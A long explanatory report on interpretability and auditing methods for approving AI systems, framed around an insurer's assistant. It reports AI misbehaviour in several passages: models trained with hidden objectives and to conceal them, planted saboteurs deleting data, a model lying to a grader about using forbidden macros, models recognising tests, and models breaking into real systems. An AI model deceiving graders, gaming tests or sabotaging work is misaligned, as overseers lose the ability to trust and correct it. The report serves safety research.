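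The comparison with surgeons is weaker for rare errors because surgeons, like the insurer's employees, do not all share the same flaw. The point about independent checks is more useful to the insurer. A program that checks every reply about cover against the contract database and blocks the wrong ones protects customers even if no one can explain how the model writes its replies.

### Why a neural network has no such line

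A language model's weights also describe its computation completely, and anyone with white-box access can print them out. The trouble is that every part of the printout looks alike. A typical unit in the network, called a neuron, multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total if it is positive:

a = max(0, Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b)

Here the xᵢ are the incoming numbers, and training sets the weights wᵢ and the constant b. A large model carries out billions of multiplications for each token, and none has a label such as "flood exclusion". *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, contrasts this with ordinary software, which does what it does because a person programmed it to. Developers of a language model set the conditions for training, and the mechanism emerges from that training.

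Some neurons stand for a single concept, but Amodei reports that the vast majority mix many unrelated words and concepts, which makes a model harder to understand. Researchers call this mixing superposition, and it allows a model to represent more concepts than it has neurons.

A toy example shows how superposition works and how it can fail. Two activations have to represent three kinds of damage, each with its own pair of values.

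| Damage | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | 1 | 0 |
| Fire | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Theft | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To detect theft, a later part of the network multiplies each of the two activations by the corresponding value in the theft row and adds the products. For a claim about theft alone, the result is 1 for theft and −0.5 for both flood and fire. If the network counts any result above 0.6 as present, it gets every claim with a single kind of damage right. But when a claim involves both fire and theft, the fire and theft pairs add up to −1 and 0, and the results for both fall to 0.5, so the network detects neither.

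The failure happens because three concepts share two activations, even though no single number in the table is wrong. It appears only when two kinds of damage occur together. Anyone can find it on paper in a table this small, but a real model has many layers with thousands of activations each, and nobody has a list of the concepts in them.

### Degrees of understanding

Researchers can still learn a good deal about a model without reading it like code. The table lists five degrees of understanding and what the insurer could conclude from each.

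| What someone knows | Example from the assistant | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for one output | The word "basement" caused this refusal | A conclusion about this request, and an idea for further tests | Whether other refusals have the same cause |
| A probe for one internal state | A detector for "this contract excludes floods" | A check on every request in use | Whether the model acts on the information |
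| A partial list of features | Internal concepts for exclusions, addresses and expired policies | A search for unexpected concepts | Whatever the list omits |
| A traced circuit | The steps from address to policy to answer | Predictions about similar untested requests | Other routes to the same answer |
| A complete account | A procedure that matches the model on every possible request | Ruling out a fault in the model | Faults in the rest of the system |

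A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as its input. Researchers collect requests in which some state is present and others in which it is absent, record the activations, and fit a set of weights v and a constant c so that

s = 1 / (1 + exp(−(v · a + c)))

comes out close to 1 when the state is present and close to 0 when it is absent. Here a is the list of activations.

A successful probe shows that a model contains the information, but the model may not use it. Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study that found a gap of 53 percentage points between detecting hazard information in a model's internals and the model's output behaviour. They take this as evidence that understanding a model may not improve its outputs. The insurer might be able to use such a gap. If a probe detects that the contract excludes floods but the reply confirms flood cover, the mismatch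 is a reason to stop the reply.

A circuit is a chain of internal steps. Amodei describes one that Anthropic traced in a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The concept "Dallas" activates "Texas", which together with "capital" activates "Austin". Someone who knows this circuit can predict answers to questions nobody has asked, such as one about Houston. If researchers traced the assistant's steps and found that it takes the address from the customer's message instead of the contract, they could predict trouble for customers who own two warehouses. But other, untraced circuits may also contribute to an answer. By 2025 Anthropic's researchers had found a small number of circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

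Even a complete account of the weights would not cover everything the insurer approves. For example, server faults at Anthropic in the summer of 2025 made its models' answers worse without changing the weights.

### Features and the part left over

The most ambitious attempt to undo superposition uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of simpler features. It takes a list of activations x and calculates

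f = max(0, Wx + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The list f is much longer than x and gives the strength of each feature, and x̂ is an attempt to rebuild x from those strengths. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The sum penalises features for being active, so only a few are active at once. This makes it easier to work out what each one represents. The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the features do not explain.

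Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, including one for hedging or hesitating and one for genres of music that express discontent. He thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. On that estimate the researchers had found about 3% of them, but nobody knows the true total. An insurer could search the 30 million features for a link between old policies and flood cover, find nothing, and learn little about the features not yet found.

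The unexplained part also matters to the model's performance. A tester can measure how much by replacing the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. That estimate was for a single layer, and tracing circuits requires autoencoders at several. It is an extrapolation in a forum comment and predates later designs, but it is a reason not to treat the unexplained part as noise.

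Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that they reduced the reconstruction error without knowing what a given error implied about the method's usefulness. They had predicted that a classifier built on a few sparse autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one, but this was largely false. Sparse autoencoders were also less effective than prompting and further training at changing a model's behaviour in the steering benchmarks that Konrad and colleagues cite.

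Sparse autoencoders did better when researchers didn't know what they were looking for. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda calls them "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations. They did worse than linear probes and steering vectors, which are fixed amounts that researchers add to the activations, at detecting or changing a concept that researchers could already name.

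This result is more encouraging for the insurer than the others, because the insurer doesn't know what causes its rare error. It could use a list of odd features associated with flood questions to decide where to concentrate an importance sample. The insurer would then estimate the failure rate from the sample, so an incomplete list would make the estimate somewhat less efficient but not invalid, as long as the sample still included other kinds of request.

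### Explanations that fit the examples

Researchers normally check a proposed explanation against examples, but a wrong explanation can pass. In work cited by Konrad and colleagues, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, a device engineers understand completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time and recorded which of three video games still started. Some transistors were essential only to *Donkey Kong*. A researcher might call these the Donkey Kong transistors, and every observation would support the name, but they perform simple operations that aren't specific to any game.

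Explanations in ordinary prose carry the same risk. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model together. One copy turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the copies could in principle settle on wording that helps the reconstruction but misleads a human reader.

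In their evaluations, the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training progressed. They also used other methods to confirm the case studies they drew from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique published online, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and that the model writing the descriptions can hallucinate. Independent confirmation answers these objections for a few important findings, but not for a monitor that describes millions of replies, because nobody can confirm every description.

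Checking an explanation on examples also brings back the problem that understanding was supposed to solve. Suppose researchers reduce the assistant's handling of cover to a short procedure that predicts its answer on 99.99% of requests. Even that accuracy would leave 100 requests in a million unexplained, and these could include all five false confirmations. The researchers would need 3 million comparisons without a mismatch to show that the procedure and the assistant disagree at most once in a million requests, by the same rule of three that applies to the assistant's errors.

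A short procedure would still help, because a computer could compare its answers with the model's. Experts would only have to check that the procedure is correct, instead of judging millions of replies. The test would need just as many samples, but judging them would no longer be the main obstacle. No one has yet produced such a procedure for a language model that answers questions about insurance, and the comparisons would be useful only to the extent that the test questions resemble real requests.

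### Proofs and estimates from the weights

An account of a model's mechanism avoids the limits of sampling only if its conclusions are derived from the weights by calculation. The strictest way to do this is with a mathematical proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 very small models. The models were transformers, the kind of network used in language models, but their only task was to pick the largest of a few numbers.

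Running such a model on every input proves its accuracy, so the researchers looked for shorter proofs. They found that shorter proofs generally needed more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful understanding gave better guarantees. They also found that the main difficulty in going further is that small unexplained errors accumulate. If each of 100 steps has an unexplained error of up to 0.01, a proof has to allow for all the errors having the same sign, for a total of 1. If the errors were random, they would mostly cancel and the total would typically be 0.1 or less. The proof therefore guarantees much less than the model probably achieves, and the gap widens as models get larger.

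The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to replace proof with estimation. According to *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026), the goal is to estimate how often a model will fail catastrophically by analysing the algorithm it has learned, without having seen any such failure. ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and it applies this rule to every component of a model as well as to the whole.

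If the method worked, it would address the insurer's problem, because a calculation from the weights would not require waiting for failures.

The group's best result so far is for multilayer perceptrons, simple networks made of layers of neurons like the one described above. The group's algorithm uses a network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs, and needs less computation than sampling to reach a given accuracy. But the weights are random too, and the accuracy is an average over many such networks, so the result guarantees little about any particular network. A trained language model has structure that random weights lack, and customers' requests do not follow a simple formula. Winer lists both as problems the group has yet to solve.

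He also explains why checking each part of a model separately isn't enough. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptive, but a network of harmless neurons can be deceptive because of how they interact. The analysis has to break the model into simple pieces that cannot combine to produce a bad outcome. In the toy example, the values for fire and theft fail inspection when combined, although each passes alone.

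Researchers have therefore proved properties of tiny trained networks and estimated properties of random ones, but neither kind of network is close to a system that an insurer would want to approve.

### How the laboratories changed direction

In the best-known essay making the case for understanding, Amodei argues that companies avoid using AI in high-stakes financial and safety-critical work partly because nobody can fully set limits on its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful, and that better interpretability would help bound the possible errors. He hopes for the equivalent of a brain scan, a check-up with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, and would bet strongly on having one within five to ten years. Anthropic's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

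Detecting most problems is a more modest aim than a complete account, but it could still affect an approval. Suppose the insurer thinks there is a 20% chance that its assistant has a serious fault, and a scan would find nine such faults out of ten without raising false alarms. After a clean scan, the chance is

(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%

Prior evidence like this would reduce the number of tests the insurer needs. The calculation requires a defensible figure for how many faults the scan finds. Researchers try to measure this by planting faults in models and asking auditors to find them.

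Amodei did not want governments to require such scans yet. He thought the methods were so undeveloped that it was unclear what a law should require, and he preferred a rule that companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to arguments like his, disputes that interpretability research is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. Its author once held the view it criticises.

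In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Nanda, Engels and colleagues describe near-complete reverse-engineering as "far out of reach". They do not rule out that it could work with more time and investment, and they do not call for others to stop. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and measures progress on concrete tasks. Nanda went further in an interview with Robert Wiblin, saying he saw no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

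The leading example shows how a small amount of understanding can improve a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The researchers did not need a full account of the model to show that 0% was wrong, but the correction was only partial, so 8% is not a reliable estimate of the rate in real use.

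*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that this approach favours methods that beat simpler ones on a chosen task over methods that produce understanding. This is a drawback for approval, because work on concrete tasks can supply better tests and monitors but is unlikely to produce the complete accounts that would let an approver rule out a fault.

Anthropic has since made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the company's interpretability team used to aim mainly to fully understand neural networks, and now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that a model's outputs and written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that the chain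 of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents in which AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. These investigations often depend on finding out what was happening inside the model at the time.

Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on tools for translating activations into text, but Lindsey judges that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be the primary line of defence. The need for white-box methods is therefore growing mostly because outputs now provide weaker evidence, and approvers should not take this need as a sign that the methods have matured.

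### Bank model-risk guidance

In 2011, US bank regulators asked for a form of understanding in their guidance on model risk, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 11-7. They told banks to compare a model's results with actual outcomes and also to evaluate its conceptual soundness, meaning whether its design, assumptions and data made sense for its purpose. Under this guidance, a reviewer would have grounds to object to a credit model that predicted defaults well but treated missed payments as a sign of reliability.

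Conceptual soundness is easier to judge in a model with 20 variables than in a language model, because an analyst can defend or reject each variable's weight. A reviewer of a language model can usefully ask how the developer chose the training data and whether the system suits the task, but the answers reveal little about the procedure the model has learned.

On 17 April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 guidance, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) describes the new guidance as risk-based, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell says it is more flexible and defines a model more narrowly. The OCC expects it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

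The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must resolve many of the concerns about these systems on their own. According to *Bank Regulators Issue Updated Guidance on Use of Risk Management Models*, the agencies planned a separate request for information about them. The guidance may therefore apply to a bank's credit-scoring model, in which an analyst can explain every weight, but not to the chatbot that answers its customers.

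## Experiments that compare testing with inspection of internals

Researchers measure how many flaws an audit finds by training a model to have a particular flaw and giving it to investigators who don't know what the flaw is. Some investigators can only talk to the model, while others can also search its training data or examine its activations. The researchers then grade the investigators' reports.

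Researchers call this exercise an auditing game because it imitates an alignment audit, in which auditors investigate whether a model has unwanted goals or behaviours. They call the doctored model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

### A model with a hidden objective

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward model, a second model that scores answers by imitating human ratings. The researchers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving a high score to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained the Claude model on documents describing all 52, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited the other five. Only the documents linked those five to the rest, so the researchers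 concluded that the model had learned the general objective of doing whatever reward models were said to score highly. They also trained it not to reveal this objective.

Four teams investigated the target without knowing how the researchers had trained it. After exploring it freely, each team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. The three teams that could search a sample of the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which had no training data, failed.

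One researcher on the best-performing team used a sparse autoencoder to find the decisive documents in 90 minutes. The researcher gave the target a sentence about an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours and examined the features it activated. One feature responded most strongly to passages about reward model errors, which came from the invented documents.

### Internals or training data?

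The team behind the 90-minute result could have managed without seeing the target's internals, as long as it had the training data. The result looks like a success for interpretability, and it at first astonished Anthropic's researchers. They then typed the same sentence into an ordinary search tool that ranks documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the incriminating documents just as well.

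The autoencoder had a clearer advantage when the researchers started from a symptom, such as chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for similar text turns up only more recipes. But the researchers found features about reward-model mistakes that were active while the target model wrote the recipe. They switched these on and off and showed that the features caused the chocolate to appear.

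The fourth team's failure is only limited evidence that access to the training data made a difference. Even if it made none, there was a one in four chance that the one team to fail would be the team without the data. The teams' access to the model also varied. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, and adds that there may be no small set of documents that explains a real fault.

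### Automated investigators

People who have learned the answer to an auditing game cannot play it again, and expert auditors are scarce. In 2025 Anthropic built three AI agents that could repeat the work as often as needed:

- One held hundreds of probing conversations with a model in parallel. It uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review many suspicious transcripts to pick them out.
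- One wrote tests for a behaviour that a researcher had named. In 88% of runs, its test could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- One investigated the hidden objective, using conversation, a search of the training data and interpretability tools. It succeeded in 13% of single runs, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies and combined their findings.

Four independent attempts with a 13% chance each would include at least one success about 43% of the time. In a real audit, however, nobody knows the correct answer in advance, so an auditor would still have to recognise which of the four reports was right.

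Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search tool were both key to the third agent's wins, but their contributions were hard to separate. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the target, but failed with one trained without the invented documents. The autoencoder may have largely been an elaborate way to search those documents.

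In 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reran the game to try to remove this ambiguity. They used their natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in prose, and trained it only on generic text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with this tool identified the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Of the results from this game, this one best supports the view that internals can reveal something an auditor could not get by searching the training data.

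Several details limit how far the result applies to real audits. The researchers read activations from a layer just before the model's midpoint, because earlier work had located a relevant feature there. When they trained the tool on a later layer, its descriptions never mentioned reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know in advance which layer to read. The researchers also changed the marking scheme they had inherited, after finding that it gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals. They checked the new scheme against their own marks on 22 reports.

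The tool did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen, such as chocolate in a recipe, to its cause. The insurer's test has not yet produced a false confirmation, so the insurer has no such behaviour to investigate.

Searching the training data was still the easier method for agents that had access to it. Agents that could search only the early training data, which contained the invented documents, found them almost immediately, and the new tool gave them no benefit. Agents with all the training data did worse because they tended to assume that the fault came from the later stages of training and searched there.

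### Fifty-six planted flaws

A tool that works on one doctored model may work only because of how researchers doctored it. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of research papers, makes this objection to the early auditing games, which used only a handful of models. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a broader test with 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, resistance to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country.

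An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 investigations in total. The agent could end each investigation with up to ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another model judged any of them correct.

| Tools added to ordinary conversation | Result |
|---|---|
| None | About 37% success |
| The model writes the user's messages, or continues plain text, from a wide range of prompts | Over 50% success, the best overall |
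| Activation oracle, a model that answers questions about another model's activations | The best tool using internals; beat conversation on 8 of 14 behaviours in one group of models |
| Vectors added to the activations to steer the model | Beat conversation on 6 behaviours |
| Sparse autoencoder, or a reading of which tokens a middle layer favours | More limited help |

The most successful tools use only outputs. One model, for example, extravagantly praised the work of Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Ordinary conversation rarely exposed this, because the agent testing the model had no reason to pose as an Anthropic researcher. When the agent had the model write users' messages, some began by saying that the user worked at Anthropic. The agent sent those messages back to the model, saw the praise and identified the behaviour.

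A company that rents its model may be unable to use this method, because a chat service usually returns only the assistant's replies. The investigators' work was "output-based" in the sense that they did not see the internals, but they had more control over the model than many customers do.

Inspecting internals helped the agent identify some behaviours that it missed through conversation alone. In one group of models that resisted AI regulation, the agent never identified the behaviour through conversation, but identified it 88% of the time with an activation oracle. In another group with the same behaviour, the sparse autoencoder features most active across 50 general prompts included several about AI governance and regulation. The agent then asked about these subjects and confirmed the behaviour. The insurer could use a similar lead to decide which policies to test.

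Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce the right evidence without helping the investigator. The investigating agents often used a good tool only five to ten times before going back to conversation. Some followed false leads, and others saw the planted behaviour but took it for an incidental quirk. To know how well an audit works, an organisation therefore has to measure the investigator and the tools together.

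The success rates provide little information about false alarms, because every model in the benchmark has a planted flaw and wrong guesses are not penalised. An auditor who reported ten suspicions about every model would be of little use to someone deciding whether to approve one. The benchmark also covers only 14 behaviours, although each set of tools was used in 896 investigations. For a claim about flaws in general, the effective sample size is much closer to 14 than to 896, and the lead of the output-based tools could shrink or grow with a different list of behaviours.

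### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Researchers who have a model from before and after some additional training can look for flaws in what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes two ways of doing this, and tests both on AuditBench. The first subtracts the old weights from the new ones and breaks each resulting table of numbers into simple patterns, ordered from strongest to weakest:

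W_new − W_old = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each σ is the strength of a pattern, and u and v are the lists of numbers that define it. The method keeps only the first pattern. This was enough to isolate planted behaviours, which means the training had concentrated much of its effect in one direction.

The second method exaggerates the differences between the two versions' token scores without changing the weights. Suppose a revealing token has odds of 1 in 100,000 in the new version, and its score is 4 points higher than in the old one. Tripling that gap adds 8 points to the score, which multiplies the odds by about 3,000. If the other tokens' scores stay the same, the token now appears about 3% of the time, so a tester would soon see it. The paper calls this method black-box, though it needs token scores that many suppliers don't provide.

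Individual neurons offer another way to compare versions. Most neurons respond to many unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what each neuron contributes to the model's output. A neuron adds

a · w

to the model's running calculation, where a is its activation and w is a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. One neuron in a small Llama model promotes the word "John" both in a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have nothing in common, but the neuron's contribution is the same. In the cases the researchers sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

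In the companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. They identified the neurons behind the planted behaviour, and these helped an auditor find it. The models they tested included some with backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, some that had become broadly harmful after training on a narrow task, and some that had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output.

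Neurons could also be useful to an organisation with no examples of the error it fears, such as an insurer that has never seen a false confirmation. Unlike a probe, Shone and Dunlap's neurons need no labelled examples. They detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on examples. It is unclear whether any neuron would respond to a mistake about flood cover, because such a mistake need not look harmful.

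The same study includes a case where output tests supported the wrong conclusion. Developers sometimes use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, then check that its score on questions about the subject has fallen. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had undergone unlearning for cybersecurity knowledge and found that most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. The lower scores accurately measured the models' answers but were poor evidence that the knowledge was gone.

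In all these comparisons, the researchers have a version of the model from before the flaw, which the insurer lacks. When researchers plant a flaw through a short burst of extra training, the flaw makes up much of the difference between the two versions. A confusion about old policies that has been in the model since its first training would be in both versions, so it would cancel out when one is subtracted from the other.

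### Three saboteurs found from their outputs

AI companies also use planted flaws to check their release procedures. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign models. They did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit.

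An automated agent tested the five models in a wide range of simulated situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and said he would try hard to block a broad release. He put it below 50% for the benign models, though they showed some warning signs that a real audit would have followed up.

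Working alone, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts of the other two, but it lost that evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts and averaged their scores. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.08, which is easy to miss if the benign models also behave oddly now and then, as these did. The researcher caught the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts himself. The insurer's average quality score has the same weakness, and reading the worst replies is a remedy that takes little effort when a judge can identify them.

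Treutlein and colleagues describe no interpretability tools in this audit. The audit relied on the models' actions and written reasoning, so output-based evidence was enough for a recommendation to block a release.

But the numbers are small. A method that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time, and two benign models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. The researcher also knew that he was looking for sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say that auditing would be much harder if a model's harmful actions looked like honest mistakes. Auditors might then have to measure average performance over many tasks, which the automated agents did not do effectively. The insurer's rare error falls into this category because a false confirmation of cover looks like, and probably is, an honest mistake.

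### What inspection added to real release audits

Anthropic has also examined internals when auditing models it intended to release. In the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described earlier, suppressing the model's recognition of tests raised its rate of misaligned behaviour from 0% to about 8%. In 2026 Anthropic used natural language autoencoders in its audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe several findings and their independent checks on them.

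Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. Reading the replies revealed the fault but not its cause. In one conversation that mentioned vodka, descriptions of the activations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of another language. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples.

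In a case closer to the insurer's, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and then relied on its own result. A second method, which traces how features influence an answer, supported this explanation.

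The model's answer happened to be right, but the same mechanism could cause errors in an assistant that looks up contracts. If the assistant reaches the answer "covered" before the database returns "not covered", it may give the customer the wrong answer even though the lookup worked. The insurer can test for this without inspecting the model's internals by changing what the database returns and checking whether the reply changes.

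In the audit of Mythos Preview, the rules of one training task prohibited macros, which are shortcuts for repeated code. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. A person who read the program could have caught the false statement. Descriptions of the model's activations added evidence about the statement's purpose, because they referred to misleading the grader.

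In these three cases the outputs already contained the misbehaviour, and inspection helped to explain it. But a model can recognise a test without writing anything about it. When Anthropic tested whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the descriptions contained signs that it recognised the test in 16% of cases, though it never said so. Such signs appeared in less than 1% of real conversations.

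These percentages are useful for comparing tests but do not measure how often a model recognises a test. The researchers used the tool to describe activations at 50 randomly chosen tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test, so a different number of tokens could have given a different percentage. In a blackmail scenario, suspicion of a test appeared more often in the model's own output than in the descriptions. Sampling more tokens would help but would take much more computation, since the tool writes hundreds of tokens to describe a single activation. If each description took 300 tokens, describing every token in a 300-token reply would take 90,000 tokens.

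Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report that any of these findings stopped or delayed a release. The language fault affected early versions of Opus 4.6, so finding its cause helped during development, before the finished model needed approval. Evidence that a model recognises tests affects approval more directly, because it is a reason to give good test results less weight. Anthropic nevertheless released Sonnet 4.5 after finding that its score of 0% was too favourable. A limited correction like this can affect an approver's confidence without changing the decision.

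### From planted flaws to the insurer's error

Planted flaws are probably easier to find than natural ones. Researchers often plant them by training the model on documents or conversations about the behaviour, which can leave concepts in the model that a tool can detect. The insurer's rare error may have no such concept behind it. If the assistant confuses two policies with similar wording, an auditor might find features for both policies and nothing that looks wrong.

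How researchers plant a flaw also affects how easily auditors find it. In AuditBench, models trained on invented documents about a behaviour were much easier to audit than models trained on example conversations of the same behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise concludes that what interpretability finds in such models depends strongly on how researchers trained them. A success rate from one set of planted flaws may therefore not apply to another, let alone to flaws that nobody planted.

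However, researchers usually train their models not to admit the planted behaviour, and ordinary business errors involve no such training. Asking the insurer's assistant how it decides whether a policy covers floods might therefore reveal a consistent misunderstanding, though it would be less likely to reveal an occasional slip.

Even if the success rates did carry over, they would support only modest confidence. In the earlier example, a clean result from a scan that finds nine faults out of ten lowered the chance of a serious fault from 20% to about 2.4%. If the audit finds only half of such faults, roughly the success rate of the best tools in AuditBench, the chance is

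(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8) ≈ 11%

The audit would have usefully reduced the insurer's uncertainty, but an 11% chance of a serious fault is still high when one error can cost a million dollars.

Even this estimate is doubtful because the insurer's error is so rare. Many of the planted behaviours appear in nearly every conversation, and the agent found those easily without special tools. The saboteurs misbehaved less often in some settings. On one set of coding tasks, under 1% of responses contained clear sabotage, but that is still far more frequent than the insurer's one error in 200,000 requests. None of these experiments measures how often inspecting internals misses a rare error in ordinary business use.

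Researchers could measure how often inspection catches errors by collecting errors that real systems have made and giving those systems to investigators who haven't been told about the errors. They would also have to include systems with no known error, to count false alarms, and compare the results with those of output tests that use the same resources. If the investigators found all the errors in a set of 29, the researchers could say with 95% confidence that inspection catches at least 90% of errors of that kind.

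## Combining evidence according to the stakes

The insurer cannot afford a test that would measure how often its assistant makes the rare error, and an audit that finds about half of planted flaws is not conclusive either. But the insurer can partly control how much each error costs. If it can reduce that cost enough, a rough estimate of the error rate may be enough for approval.

### Limiting the damage

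The expected yearly loss from the rare error is

N · p · (1 − d) · L

where N is the number of requests a year, p is the probability of the error, d is the share of errors that someone catches in time, and L is the cost of each one that gets through. Tests and inspection of internals provide information about p. The insurer can raise d by having employees check replies, and lower L by capping what the assistant can commit the company to.

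| Measure | Errors that get through each year | Cost of each | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | $1 million | $5 million |
| Human check that catches 80% | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Cap of $10,000 | 5 | $10,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | 1 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

With the cap, the rare error costs less than the common one, which still costs $200,000 a year.

The cap also reduces the amount of testing needed. Suppose the insurer wants 95% confidence that the rare error will cost no more than $1 million a year on average. Without a cap, it can tolerate one error per million requests and needs 3 million tests without an error. With the cap, it can tolerate 100 errors per million requests and needs only 30,000 such tests. Experts could check those replies in 1,500 hours instead of 150,000, and the assistant in the example would have an 86% chance of passing.

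A better cap limits what the assistant may do, for instance by letting it confirm cover only up to $10,000 and sending larger questions to an employee. The insurer could instead state in its terms that a confirmation from the assistant binds the company only up to $10,000. A customer who relied on a false confirmation and lost $1 million in a flood would then bear the other $990,000. This would protect the insurer but not the customer, and a court might refuse to enforce the term.

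Some harms have no such cap. A contract cannot limit the harm a wrong dose of medicine does to a patient, and nobody can make medical records private again once they are public.

Technical limits can also fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected to the open internet. A damage limit therefore needs its own test. For example, the insurer could try to get the assistant to confirm a $1 million policy and see whether the software stops the reply.

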